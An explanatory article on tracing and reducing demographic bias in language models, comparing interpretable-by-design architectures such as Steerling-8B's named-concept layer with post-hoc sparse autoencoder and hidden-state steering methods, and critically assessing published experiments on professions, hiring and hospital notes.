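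*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a related design that has reached a larger scale, with versions of 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. PRISM uses learned prototypes instead of sense vectors. Each prototype gives a fixed score to every word in the vocabulary. The model sums the scores from a few active prototypes, using non-negative weights, and adds a residual. The PRISM models' average accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of comparable ordinary models.

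A prototype's contribution is therefore as exact as a sense vector's, but a prototype does not belong to a particular word. PRISM compares its prototypes with the Transformer's internal state, which mixes information from the whole text. To trace a stereotype about nurses, an analyst would have to find out which prototypes become active in sentences about nurses, rather than look up the vectors for "nurse".

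Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that Backpacks and PRISM operate at a much smaller scale than the paper's own model, which has eight billion parameters and uses named concepts instead.

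## An eight-billion-parameter language model with a layer of named concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, learns 33,732 concepts that were named before its training began, including labels for demographic groups. A Backpack's sense vectors, by contrast, get names only after somebody inspects the words they make more likely. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

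A layer just before the output splits each word's score into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts, and a remainder. An auditor who finds a bias can look for the named concepts behind it and switch them off. Guide Labs has tried this on harmful requests but does not appear to have published a test on demographic bias.

### One score in three parts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in randomly hidden words. To write, it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them one by one, beginning where its predictions are most confident rather than at the left.

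A Transformer first turns the text into a list of 4,096 numbers for each position, called the hidden state h. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a fixed matrix to get a logit for every word in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first rebuilds the hidden state as a sum, as Madsen and colleagues explain:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of the known concepts' vectors. A small network gives each concept a weight between 0 and 1 at each position. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over about 101,000 unknown concepts, whose meanings nobody chose in advance. The third part is the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, which is the part of h that the concepts don't capture. In the finished model, the sums include only the 32 known and 128 unknown concepts with the highest weights at each position.

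The output step is linear, so the logit of any word y splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Here W_y is the list of numbers that the matrix holds for word y, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose the model is filling the blank after "The nurse said that":

| Part | Score for "she" | Score for "he" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
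| Unknown concepts | 3.9 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Residual | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Logit | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

"She" is then e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as likely as "he". An auditor can split the 0.3 from known concepts into at most 32 named terms. Removing all of them would leave a difference of 0.5, and "she" would still be 1.6 times as likely.

The split is exact because ε is defined so that the three parts add up to h. It would be exact even if the concepts were useless, since the residual would then contain everything. An edit works only if the residual keeps its old value. If the model recomputed ε after an analyst removed a concept, the new residual would restore what was removed.

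*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that left the residual out of the output and passed only k̂ + û to the last step. In later trials with smaller models, Madsen and colleagues found that removing the residual reduced capability too much, so they kept it. They randomly dropped it during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, to discourage the model from relying on it.

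### How much the named concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction passes through the concepts with this ratio:

concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

The ratio averaged 0.876 after the main training, but it also counts concepts without names. For "she" in the example, it is (1.5 + 3.9)/6.0 = 0.90, although the named concepts supply only 1.5, a quarter of the score. Neither the technical report nor the company's posts seem to give a figure for the named concepts alone, so these could account for most of a typical prediction or very little of it.

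The ratio also doesn't account for contributions that cancel out. If the known concepts add 3 to a word's score, the unknown ones subtract 3, and the residual adds 0.6, the ratio is 0.91 even though the final score equals the residual.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence that the model can do without the residual, but it doesn't separate the effect of named concepts from that of unnamed ones either. Removing û and running the same benchmarks would separate them.

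People can name some of the unknown concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling and typing errors. If a gender stereotype lies in an unknown concept, an auditor would have to find it by inspection, as Hewitt and colleagues found sense 10.

The model might also encode a stereotype in both the named and the unnamed concepts. Training penalises correlation between the two parts, k̂ and û, to discourage duplication. This measure was 1.546 at the end of the main training, and it rose to 2.863, indicating more overlap, when Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to follow instructions. If both parts contain information about a person's sex, suppressing the named concept still leaves that information in the unnamed part.

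### Labelling 11 billion passages by machine

Known concepts need labelled text, and nobody could label more than a trillion words by hand. Madsen and colleagues built a system called Atlas to do it in three steps:

1. A language model read 44 million short passages and attached free-form tags, which yielded about 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by similarity. After the researchers had discarded incoherent groups, a language model named the rest and merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,600 concepts.
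3. A smaller network learned to assign these concepts and then labelled the whole training collection, about 11 billion passages.

The researchers wrote separate lists of labels for qualities that the clustering did not cover: about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups, and 8 for matters relevant to the model's alignment. In their illustration, the sentence "Alice likes ice cream" has the labels "Female" and "Dessert". A demographic label therefore marks whom a passage mentions, not whether it treats them fairly. A high weight for "Female" is correct in a sentence about Alice, but it could indicate a stereotype in a sentence about a nurse whose sex is not stated.

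The labels apply to passages, while the model gives each concept a weight at every word. Training connects the two by computing the chance that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three words, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes this number towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it does not. But a missing label may be a mistake. If the labelling network tends to miss references to some group, Steerling-8B will learn to miss them too, just as the skin-disease model learned to miss redness on dark skin.

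The labels are somewhat noisy. A language model rated how relevant they were to passages outside the labelling network's training data. They averaged 2.94 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for the concepts derived directly from the original tags.

The researchers also asked people to check the names. For each of 100 concepts, they listed words that occur unusually often in passages with that label. Nine people looked at the lists without seeing the machine's names, wrote names of their own, and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They found one in 55% of 303 responses, while 27% were borderline and 17% found only noise. In a second round, eight people rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them:

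| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Machine | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject catalogue | 2.08 |

The machine-generated names evidently describe the labelled passages well, at least where the word lists make sense. But the sample probably included none of the 38 demographic labels, which a bias audit would need most. The study also tested the names only against text. To test them against the vectors inside Steerling-8B, the researchers had a language model compare each concept's name with the words that its vector makes more likely, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

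### Five conditions for an interpretable model

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling-8B aims to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The quantities in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output | The concept layer lies between the Transformer and the output |
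| Agreement | The explanation predicts what happens when somebody changes one of these quantities | Each logit is an exact sum of contributions |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for such changes | Training hides words and, in short phases, injects concepts |
| Interpretation | Each quantity's description fits what the quantity encodes | Training uses labelled passages |
| Coverage | The quantities account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation states what is left over | Training puts pressure on the residual to shrink |

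Agreement, a form of the intervention test, requires the observed change in a logit to be within a tolerance ξ of the predicted change. For edits inside the concept layer, ξ is zero, as it would be for an additive model or a Backpack.

The first three conditions make up causal faithfulness, meaning that the explanation correctly describes what a variable does to the output. The last two make up semantic faithfulness, meaning that the variable's name is accurate and that the readable variables matter enough to be useful. Steerling-8B's unknown concepts count towards the 0.876 used as its measure of coverage, but they cannot meet the interpretation condition because they have no descriptions.

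The researchers illustrate the difference with a variable named "sports" that also encodes gender. Suppose that a passage about a man and a passage about a woman contain the same amount of sport, but the model gives "sports" a weight of 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second. If the variable adds twice its weight to the logit of "captain", it contributes 1.8 in the first passage and 1.0 in the second. Setting it to zero lowers the logits by exactly those amounts, so causal faithfulness holds. But the gap of 0.8 comes from gender, so an auditor who trusted the name would wrongly conclude that the first passage was more about sport.

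This kind of leakage probably kept Tong and colleagues from removing gender bias by deleting gendered concepts. Madsen and colleagues guarded against it for most of the first stage of training by replacing the model's concept weights with the true labels at least half the time, which made information hidden in the weights unreliable. The second stage phased out the replacements because a model in use has no true labels, but this also removed the protection.

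None of the four interpretability measures they track would detect this kind of leakage. The measure Parisini and colleagues developed for image models could be adapted to detect it, and the test would need no new labels because the same passages already have demographic labels.

### Find, suppress and measure again

The concept layer would let an auditor test for bias quickly, without retraining the model. The auditor could write pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, divide the difference in scores among the concepts, suppress the concept with the largest share, and measure the disparity again. A harder version of the test would retrain the model without that concept, but most auditors could not run it, since the first stage of training alone used 320 processors for about 21 days.

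The model can also search its training data for passages similar to an output, which might reveal stereotyped texts about nurses. Madsen and colleagues stress that similarity does not show that a passage influenced the output.

The closest thing to a published trial of the procedure concerns safety. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) counted harmful responses to prompts about weapons, self-harm and manipulation from a public dataset. Intervening on concepts lowered the share of harmful responses from 80% to 29%, a better result than the company got by training another model of similar size on 10,000 corrective examples.

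Guide Labs used two kinds of intervention. One suppresses the concepts that were active in a harmful response, and the other copies the concept weights of the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto any prompt. Copying these weights produces a refusal regardless of what caused the harmful response, so the drop to 29% doesn't establish that the suppressed concepts caused the harmful responses. In the post, Guide Labs doesn't report the effect of suppressing random concepts, or how often the interventions made the model refuse harmless requests.

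Guide Labs is interested in group disparities. Its website lists a 2023 paper on tracing a model's bias to its training data, but the paper predates Steerling-8B.

The company's way of suppressing concepts would need to change before anyone used it to test for bias, because it subtracts only a concept's positive contributions to word scores. Madsen and colleagues chose this method because subtracting the whole contribution raises the scores of words that the concept had been lowering. When they fully subtracted a concept about publishing, for example, the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" went up. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the score of "he" and takes 1 from the score of "she". Full removal narrows the gap between the pronouns by 2, but their method narrows it by only 1, leaving half of the concept's effect.

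They also push the hidden state away from the concept in earlier layers. That change passes through the opaque Transformer, so its effect on the output cannot be predicted exactly. To test a concept's share of a disparity, an auditor should edit only the final sum.

Adding a concept to the sum is less dependable than removing one. Before the researchers trained the model specifically for this, about a third of the concepts they tried to inject never became active at any strength. After the training, injection scored 1.148 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines how strongly a text expresses the concept with how well it reads. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.156 on the earlier version of the model.

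### An outside test on medical messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether editing concepts could correct Steerling-8B's mistakes. They gave it 400 patient cases, and it recognised 51 of the 144 that described a hazard needing urgent attention. In the cases a physician had written for the study, it recognised 47 hazards and missed 85. The researchers then changed the weights of the 20 concepts most closely associated with recognising each kind of hazard.

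| Change | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values from correct cases | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute too little to the output, noting that 99.92% of the concept weights were below 0.01. But the model is designed to use only 32 known concepts at each position, so nearly all the weights are close to zero by design. The remaining 0.08% amounts to about 27 of the 33,732 concepts, which is close to 32.

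A more likely explanation is that the model could hardly do the task. It flagged 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the harmless cases. After the researchers set random concepts to zero, it flagged 31% of the hazards it had missed before and 38% of those it had caught, so its first answer barely predicted its second. Rerunning the model without any change might have given similar numbers. The study is weak evidence against concept editing in general, but any audit of bias should copy its comparison with random concepts. Without that comparison, an auditor could mistake the effect of disturbing the model for the effect of removing the right concept.

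### The cost in capability

Rudin's claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy was about structured data, such as criminal records. For language, Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average of comparable models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 57.8% for the six other models. It beat the two weakest by a few points and trailed the best, OLMo 2, by almost 16 points.

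The gap was wider after instruction training. Madsen and colleagues report that this version of Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, 26% lower than the 45.4% average of five comparable models.

These comparisons do not separate the performance loss caused by the concept layer from the effects of differences in data and computation. To isolate the layer's effect, the researchers trained smaller models with and without it. They found a small performance loss that stayed constant as the models grew, while their measures of interpretability improved. The concept layer takes up only 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. But the largest of the smaller models used about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's computation, so the claim that the loss stays the same at eight billion parameters depends on extrapolation.

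### Does the layer explain the model?

An undated forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to training any model on concept labels. The poster suspects that such training could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Once a model is trained to display readable concepts, the display is no longer independent evidence of what the model does.

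Madsen and colleagues answer this worry through the model's design. The concepts are terms in the sum that produces the output, so changing one has to change the scores. Two of their training measures also keep the residual from dominating the prediction. This is a good answer to the charge that the concepts as a group do nothing, but a weaker one for the named concepts, because the unnamed ones could account for most of the group's effect on the output and because a name can be incomplete, as in the "sports" example.

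The other objection is that the Transformer that computes the weights is opaque, as it is in a Backpack. If it has learned to associate nurses with women, it raises the weight of "Female" after the word "nurse", and this is the step that contains the stereotype. The concept layer then correctly shows that "Female" raised the score of "she". But the vector for "Female" presumably raises the scores of words like "she" in every text, so this explanation adds little to what the auditor could already see in the output.

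Madsen and colleagues promise exact answers to particular questions about an output, but they accept that most of the model is unreadable and "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". Ismail and colleagues partly remedy this by estimating how much each word of the prompt raised a concept's weight. Their method starts with the vector that stands for a hidden word, moves it in small steps to the real word's vector, and adds up the effects on the concept's weight. The hidden word is a natural starting point because hidden words appeared throughout the model's training. An auditor could use the method to confirm that "nurse" activated "Female", but not to learn how the Transformer connects the two.

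In November 2025, OpenAI researchers instead tried to make the computation itself easier to follow. They trained small Transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each node connects to only a few others. For simple tasks in computer code, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they could reduce the network to a circuit, a small set of nodes and connections that performs the task, and follow it step by step. Such a circuit could in principle show how a model gets from "nurse" to "she". But these models need far more computation than ordinary ones to perform equally well, and their nodes are unnamed, so people have to work out afterwards what each one represents.

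## Ordinary language models taken apart after training

Most language models are ordinary Transformers, without sense vectors or a layer of named concepts. Researchers can still look for a bias inside one by training a second network to rewrite its internal state as a sum of readable parts. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) examined 67 such parts of a classifier built on a language model and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to its task. The classifier then depended very little on gender, which suggests that tracing a bias may not require a special architecture. But deleting words such as "she" from the training texts works about as well, and retraining the second network from a different random start can produce different parts.

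### Rewriting an internal state as features

A Transformer computes a list of numbers for each word, called a hidden state, and each number usually responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model represents more features than the list has numbers. It represents each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites a hidden state x as

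x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed list of numbers called a feature, and its activation f is how strongly the feature is present. The constant b is the same for every word, and ε is the error, the part of x that the sum does not reproduce. Training leaves the language model unchanged. It reduces the error but penalises activations, so only a few features are active for any one word.

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders at several points in each layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as there are numbers in the hidden state, but reconstruction error still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

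The sum resembles the one in Steerling-8B's concept layer, except that nobody names the features in advance. To label a feature, an analyst reads the passages where it is most active and checks which words become more or less likely when it is removed. The label depends on which passages the analyst reads. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 has the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) found that in hospital notes it often responded to heart valve replacements.

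### Estimating an effect and then testing it

To find out whether a feature makes a model favour "he" over "she", an analyst can set its activation to zero, run the remaining layers and compare the two words' probabilities. With tens of thousands of features at each point, testing them one at a time would take too long. Marks and colleagues therefore first estimate all the effects together:

estimated effect = slope × (new activation − old activation)

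The slope is how fast the output changes as the activation rises. Predictions from the slope at a single point can be wrong when the output follows a curve. Suppose the output is tanh(f) and the activation f is 2. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 0.96, but the slope at 2 is only 0.07, so multiplying this slope by the change in activation predicts a fall of 0.14. Marks and colleagues average the slopes at ten points between the old and new activations, which in this example predicts a fall of 1.06.

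The researchers tested their estimates on verb forms, such as the choice between "is" and "are" after "The teachers". They kept the parts with the largest estimated effects and set everything else to its average value. Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of the model's performance. With single neurons instead of features, they needed about 1,500 to preserve half of it. Removing only a few of the important features from the otherwise intact model destroyed its ability to choose the right form. But the model also broke down when they removed the error terms from its main hidden states, so some of what it computes remains unreadable.

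### Male professors and female nurses

For the bias experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell professors from nurses, using Pythia-70M's hidden states for short professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do just as well in training by learning gender instead of profession. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

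The researchers found the 67 features with the largest estimated effects on the classifier's accuracy and examined each one. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero, then retrained the classifier on the original, one-sided data.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
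|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept-based classifier | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons most tied to gender removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features most tied to gender removed | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

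Gender accuracy is how often the prediction matches the person's gender if "nurse" is read as "woman" and "professor" as "man". The ideal is 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

Because the four groups are equally large, the first two columns are enough to calculate the classifier's accuracy separately for people who fit the stereotype and people who do not. Average accuracy for male professors and female nurses, who fit the stereotype, equals profession accuracy plus gender accuracy minus 50 points. For female professors and male nurses, it equals profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50 points. The original classifier was correct for 99% of the people who fit the stereotype and 24.5% of the others, a gap of 75 points. Removing the 55 features cut the gap to 8 points, and retraining cut it to 4.

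Choosing the features by human judgement worked as well as choosing them with balanced data, and better for the worst-off group. The same approach failed with neurons because almost none were interpretable. Unlike in Tong and colleagues' image classifier, retraining did not bring the bias back, perhaps because removing the features left the classifier little information about gender to relearn.

However, the task may have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a much simpler method, which deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the one-sided biographies and trains a new classifier on an early layer. This classifier reached 93.7% profession accuracy and 89.2% worst-group accuracy, slightly better than the best result from removing features.

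They also split the 55 features by location. Ten came from the autoencoder just after the input layer, where the model has not yet combined words with their context. Removing only those ten gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, while removing only the other 45 gave 58.5%. Much of the bias evidently came from individual words, so the experiment is weak evidence that autoencoders can find a bias that depends on context.

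The advantage of reading features over deleting words is that it can expose a pattern nobody suspected. Marks and colleagues did not test this advantage, because they created the bias themselves and knew what to expect.

### Hiring decisions in a realistic setting

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a bias that does depend on context. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder of discrimination law. They tested three leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B).

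With short prompts, the open models' interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some prompts, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps then grew to as much as 12 points. Mistral's gap, for example, grew from 2 to 11 points when the prompt included details about Meta.

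The commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no" with Meta's details in the prompt. Asking them to reason step by step removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the researchers added the 10% rule. Whenever the models were biased, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but similar gaps remained after they deleted it.

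The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

To correct the open models, Karvonen and Marks edited directions in their hidden states. They did not use an autoencoder. Instead, they took a separate set of invented scenarios and averaged the hidden states for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, is a race direction u. They then moved every hidden state v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

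v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the average position along u is 1.0 for one group and 3.0 for the other, so b is 2.0. A hidden state at 2.8 moves down by 0.8, one at 1.3 moves up by 0.7, and both end at 2.0. The researchers did the same for gender, at every word and in every layer.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and to less than 2.5 points in all. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma 3 and 3.7 for the smaller one. Where the models had been unbiased, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

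The same edit worked when race was only implied. The researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni group, either from a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse or from a mostly white one such as Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Moving the hidden states along the race direction greatly reduced this gap, even though the researchers had found that direction without using any colleges. This is good evidence that the college served as a proxy for race and not merely as a sign of prestige.

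The experiment traces the bias to directions but not to particular layers, because the edit changed all layers at once. It also does not show why a careers page makes the race direction affect the decision. The method needs labelled examples of each group, so it can only test for biases that someone already suspects. The researchers tested only Black and white candidates and only men and women, usually without a detailed job description.

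### A race feature in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace tried to find and correct a racial bias with autoencoder features. They used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, to predict whether a patient was Black or white. Its inputs were the features active in two versions of Gemma 2 as the models processed hospital discharge notes. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the feature most predictive of race responded to "African American" and also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

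To see whether the feature could affect decisions, the researchers increased its activation and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Increasing a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

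These increases probably overstate the feature's normal influence. The researchers chose how far to turn the feature up partly by how often the model then said "yes". They also told the model to state the patient's race before answering, so the stated race may have influenced the answer. Turning a feature up can show that it is able to change a decision, but measuring how much the model ordinarily relies on it requires removing it.

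Ahsan and Wallace therefore removed the feature while the models wrote short descriptions of invented patients. They chose three conditions to which the feature responded strongly. The table shows the share of descriptions in which the patient was Black.

| Condition | Unmodified | Prompt against stereotypes | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
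| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better than the prompt but did not reliably reduce bias in more realistic tasks, such as assessing a patient's risk from real notes. The researchers did not want the models to ignore race completely, because some clinically relevant facts are associated with it. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) also examines how to remove a bias without erasing demographic information.

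### Present but not necessarily used

A probe can show that a model's internal state contains information about race, but not that the model uses it. This limits methods that rely on probes alone. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe for each concept at each layer of an image classifier. If snow is common in pictures of huskies and the probes also detect it there, the tool marks the association as a bias shared by the data and the model. But a probe can detect snow in any layer that preserves enough of the picture, even if later layers ignore it. To show that the classifier uses snow, an analyst would still have to remove the information about it and check whether the classifier recognised fewer huskies.

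A similar gap affects *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* by Goel, Das and Chopra (2026). They trained a two-layer Transformer with 104,000 parameters on the Moral Machine, a collection of people's answers about whom a self-driving car should spare. The model's inputs are readable, since each one states a type of character, how many there are and which side they are on, but the layers that combine them are ordinary. The model predicted 77% of the answers correctly.

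The researchers looked for the source of five biases, including preferences for law-abiding people over criminals and for humans over animals. They scored each attention head, a part of a layer that determines how much one input draws on the others:

importance = Var(α) × |Corr(α, bias)|

Here α is the head's attention weight, and the bias is how strongly the model prefers the favoured group. Based on the scores, the bias against criminals was almost entirely in the first layer, and the bias against animals was mostly in the second.

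These scores are correlational. If a head's attention and the model's preference both change whenever a criminal appears, the two will correlate even if another part of the model produces the preference. Goel and colleagues ran a removal test for the model's overall moral score, but not for the separate biases. Switching off 45 of the 256 neurons in one block lowered the model's agreement with that score from 92.1% to 90.8%. They suggest correcting the bias against criminals by editing a single head in the first layer, but do not report trying it.

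### Different starting points, different features

Even a successful removal test depends on which features the autoencoder happens to find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its closest match in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Many of the unshared features were also interpretable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's internal state, not a list of the features that the model truly uses.

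The older kind of autoencoder that Marks and colleagues used was more stable, so the problem may be smaller for the biographies experiment. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also give reasons to worry less. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small, older language model, and on average, a feature from one had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another. Removing the stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which often responded to fragments of words.

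The unstable features of each autoencoder, taken together, also covered much the same directions. Two autoencoders can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. Removing either whole pair then erases the same information, but removing only one direction erases different information depending on which pair it comes from. An analyst may therefore get a more repeatable result by removing a group of related features than by attributing a bias to a single one.

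Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether the usual tests can distinguish real features from random ones. They trained autoencoders whose features had to stay close to random starting directions. These scored almost as well as normal autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and about the same on making targeted changes to a model's answers (0.73 versus 0.72).

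The restriction was fairly loose, however. Each feature needed a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with its starting direction, so it could still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to the starting one. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score for targeted changes fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. They describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders.

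In another experiment, more relevant to tracing bias, they built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in these states, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones. An autoencoder with low overall error may therefore still miss a feature that concerns a small minority group.

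An analyst who attributes a group disparity to certain features should repeat the removal with autoencoders trained from other starting points, and compare the results with those from removing the same number of randomly chosen features. The baselines in the biographies experiment do not include removing random features.

### Locating and editing

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. They used GPT-J and 652 facts, such as the country in which Paris lies. To locate that fact, for example, they scrambled the word "Paris" in the input, restored the hidden states of a few neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of "France" recovered. They then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine different layers.

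Editing a layer did not work better when the fact seemed to be located there. At layer 6, the method's usual target, the correlation between editing success and the fact's apparent location was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the fact's location raised this to only 94.8%.

One reason may be that there was little variation in success for location to explain, since the average score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, but location was related to success only in a task designed to resemble the method for locating facts. Even there, the choice of layer mattered more.

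The result does not contradict the biographies experiment, because Marks and colleagues removed the same features whose effects they had estimated. ROME instead writes new information into the weights, which can override a fact stored elsewhere, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where a bias came from. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, so they did not have to choose one.

### Could an auditor recognise a training bias?

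Features are useful to an auditor only if they lead to better conclusions about the model. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to measure an explanation's value by how much it can improve decisions. Suppose half of all models have a certain bias, so guessing is right 50% of the time. If an ideal judge who sees the explanation and knows how it relates to the bias would be right 80% of the time, the explanation is worth 30 percentage points.

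In one study, researchers trained two Transformers on online comments, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. A judge saw a text and a model's most important autoencoder features and had to decide whether that model had learned from toxic comments. With three features, an ideal judge could achieve about 96% of the possible improvement.

The actual judge was Qwen3-14B, a language model used in place of a person. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and rose by only 2, 3 and 4 percentage points with three, four and five features, respectively. The features contained nearly all the information needed, but the judge could use little of it. A person might do better or worse. The test also concerned toxic training data, which is not the same as a disparity between groups.

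### Comparison with designs that are readable from the start

On records such as criminal histories or benefit applications, an additive network is often about as accurate as an opaque model, so there is little reason to build an opaque model and take it apart afterwards.

For language, the case for ordinary models is stronger. Steerling-8B is less capable than comparable models and apparently has no published test on demographic bias. Karvonen and Marks, by contrast, greatly reduced the gaps in existing models of up to 27 billion parameters, mostly with little loss of general ability.

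Autoencoders can also help explain the part of the computation that stays opaque in a Backpack or Steerling-8B, because an analyst can train them on every layer of an ordinary model and follow the steps from one layer to the next. Marks and colleagues did this for verb forms. They found some features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others that carry this information past an intervening clause to the verb. Nobody seems to have published an equally detailed account of how a model produces a gender stereotype.

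Unlike a Backpack's sense vectors, features in a middle layer do not make exact contributions to the logits. Removing one changes what all the later layers compute, so the analyst has to run the model to learn the effect, and the effects of several features need not add up. For example, if two features both carry gender and either is enough to trigger a stereotype, only removing both eliminates the stereotype. An autoencoder also fails the first of Madsen and colleagues' five conditions for inherent interpretability, because the model does not use the autoencoder's features to compute its output.

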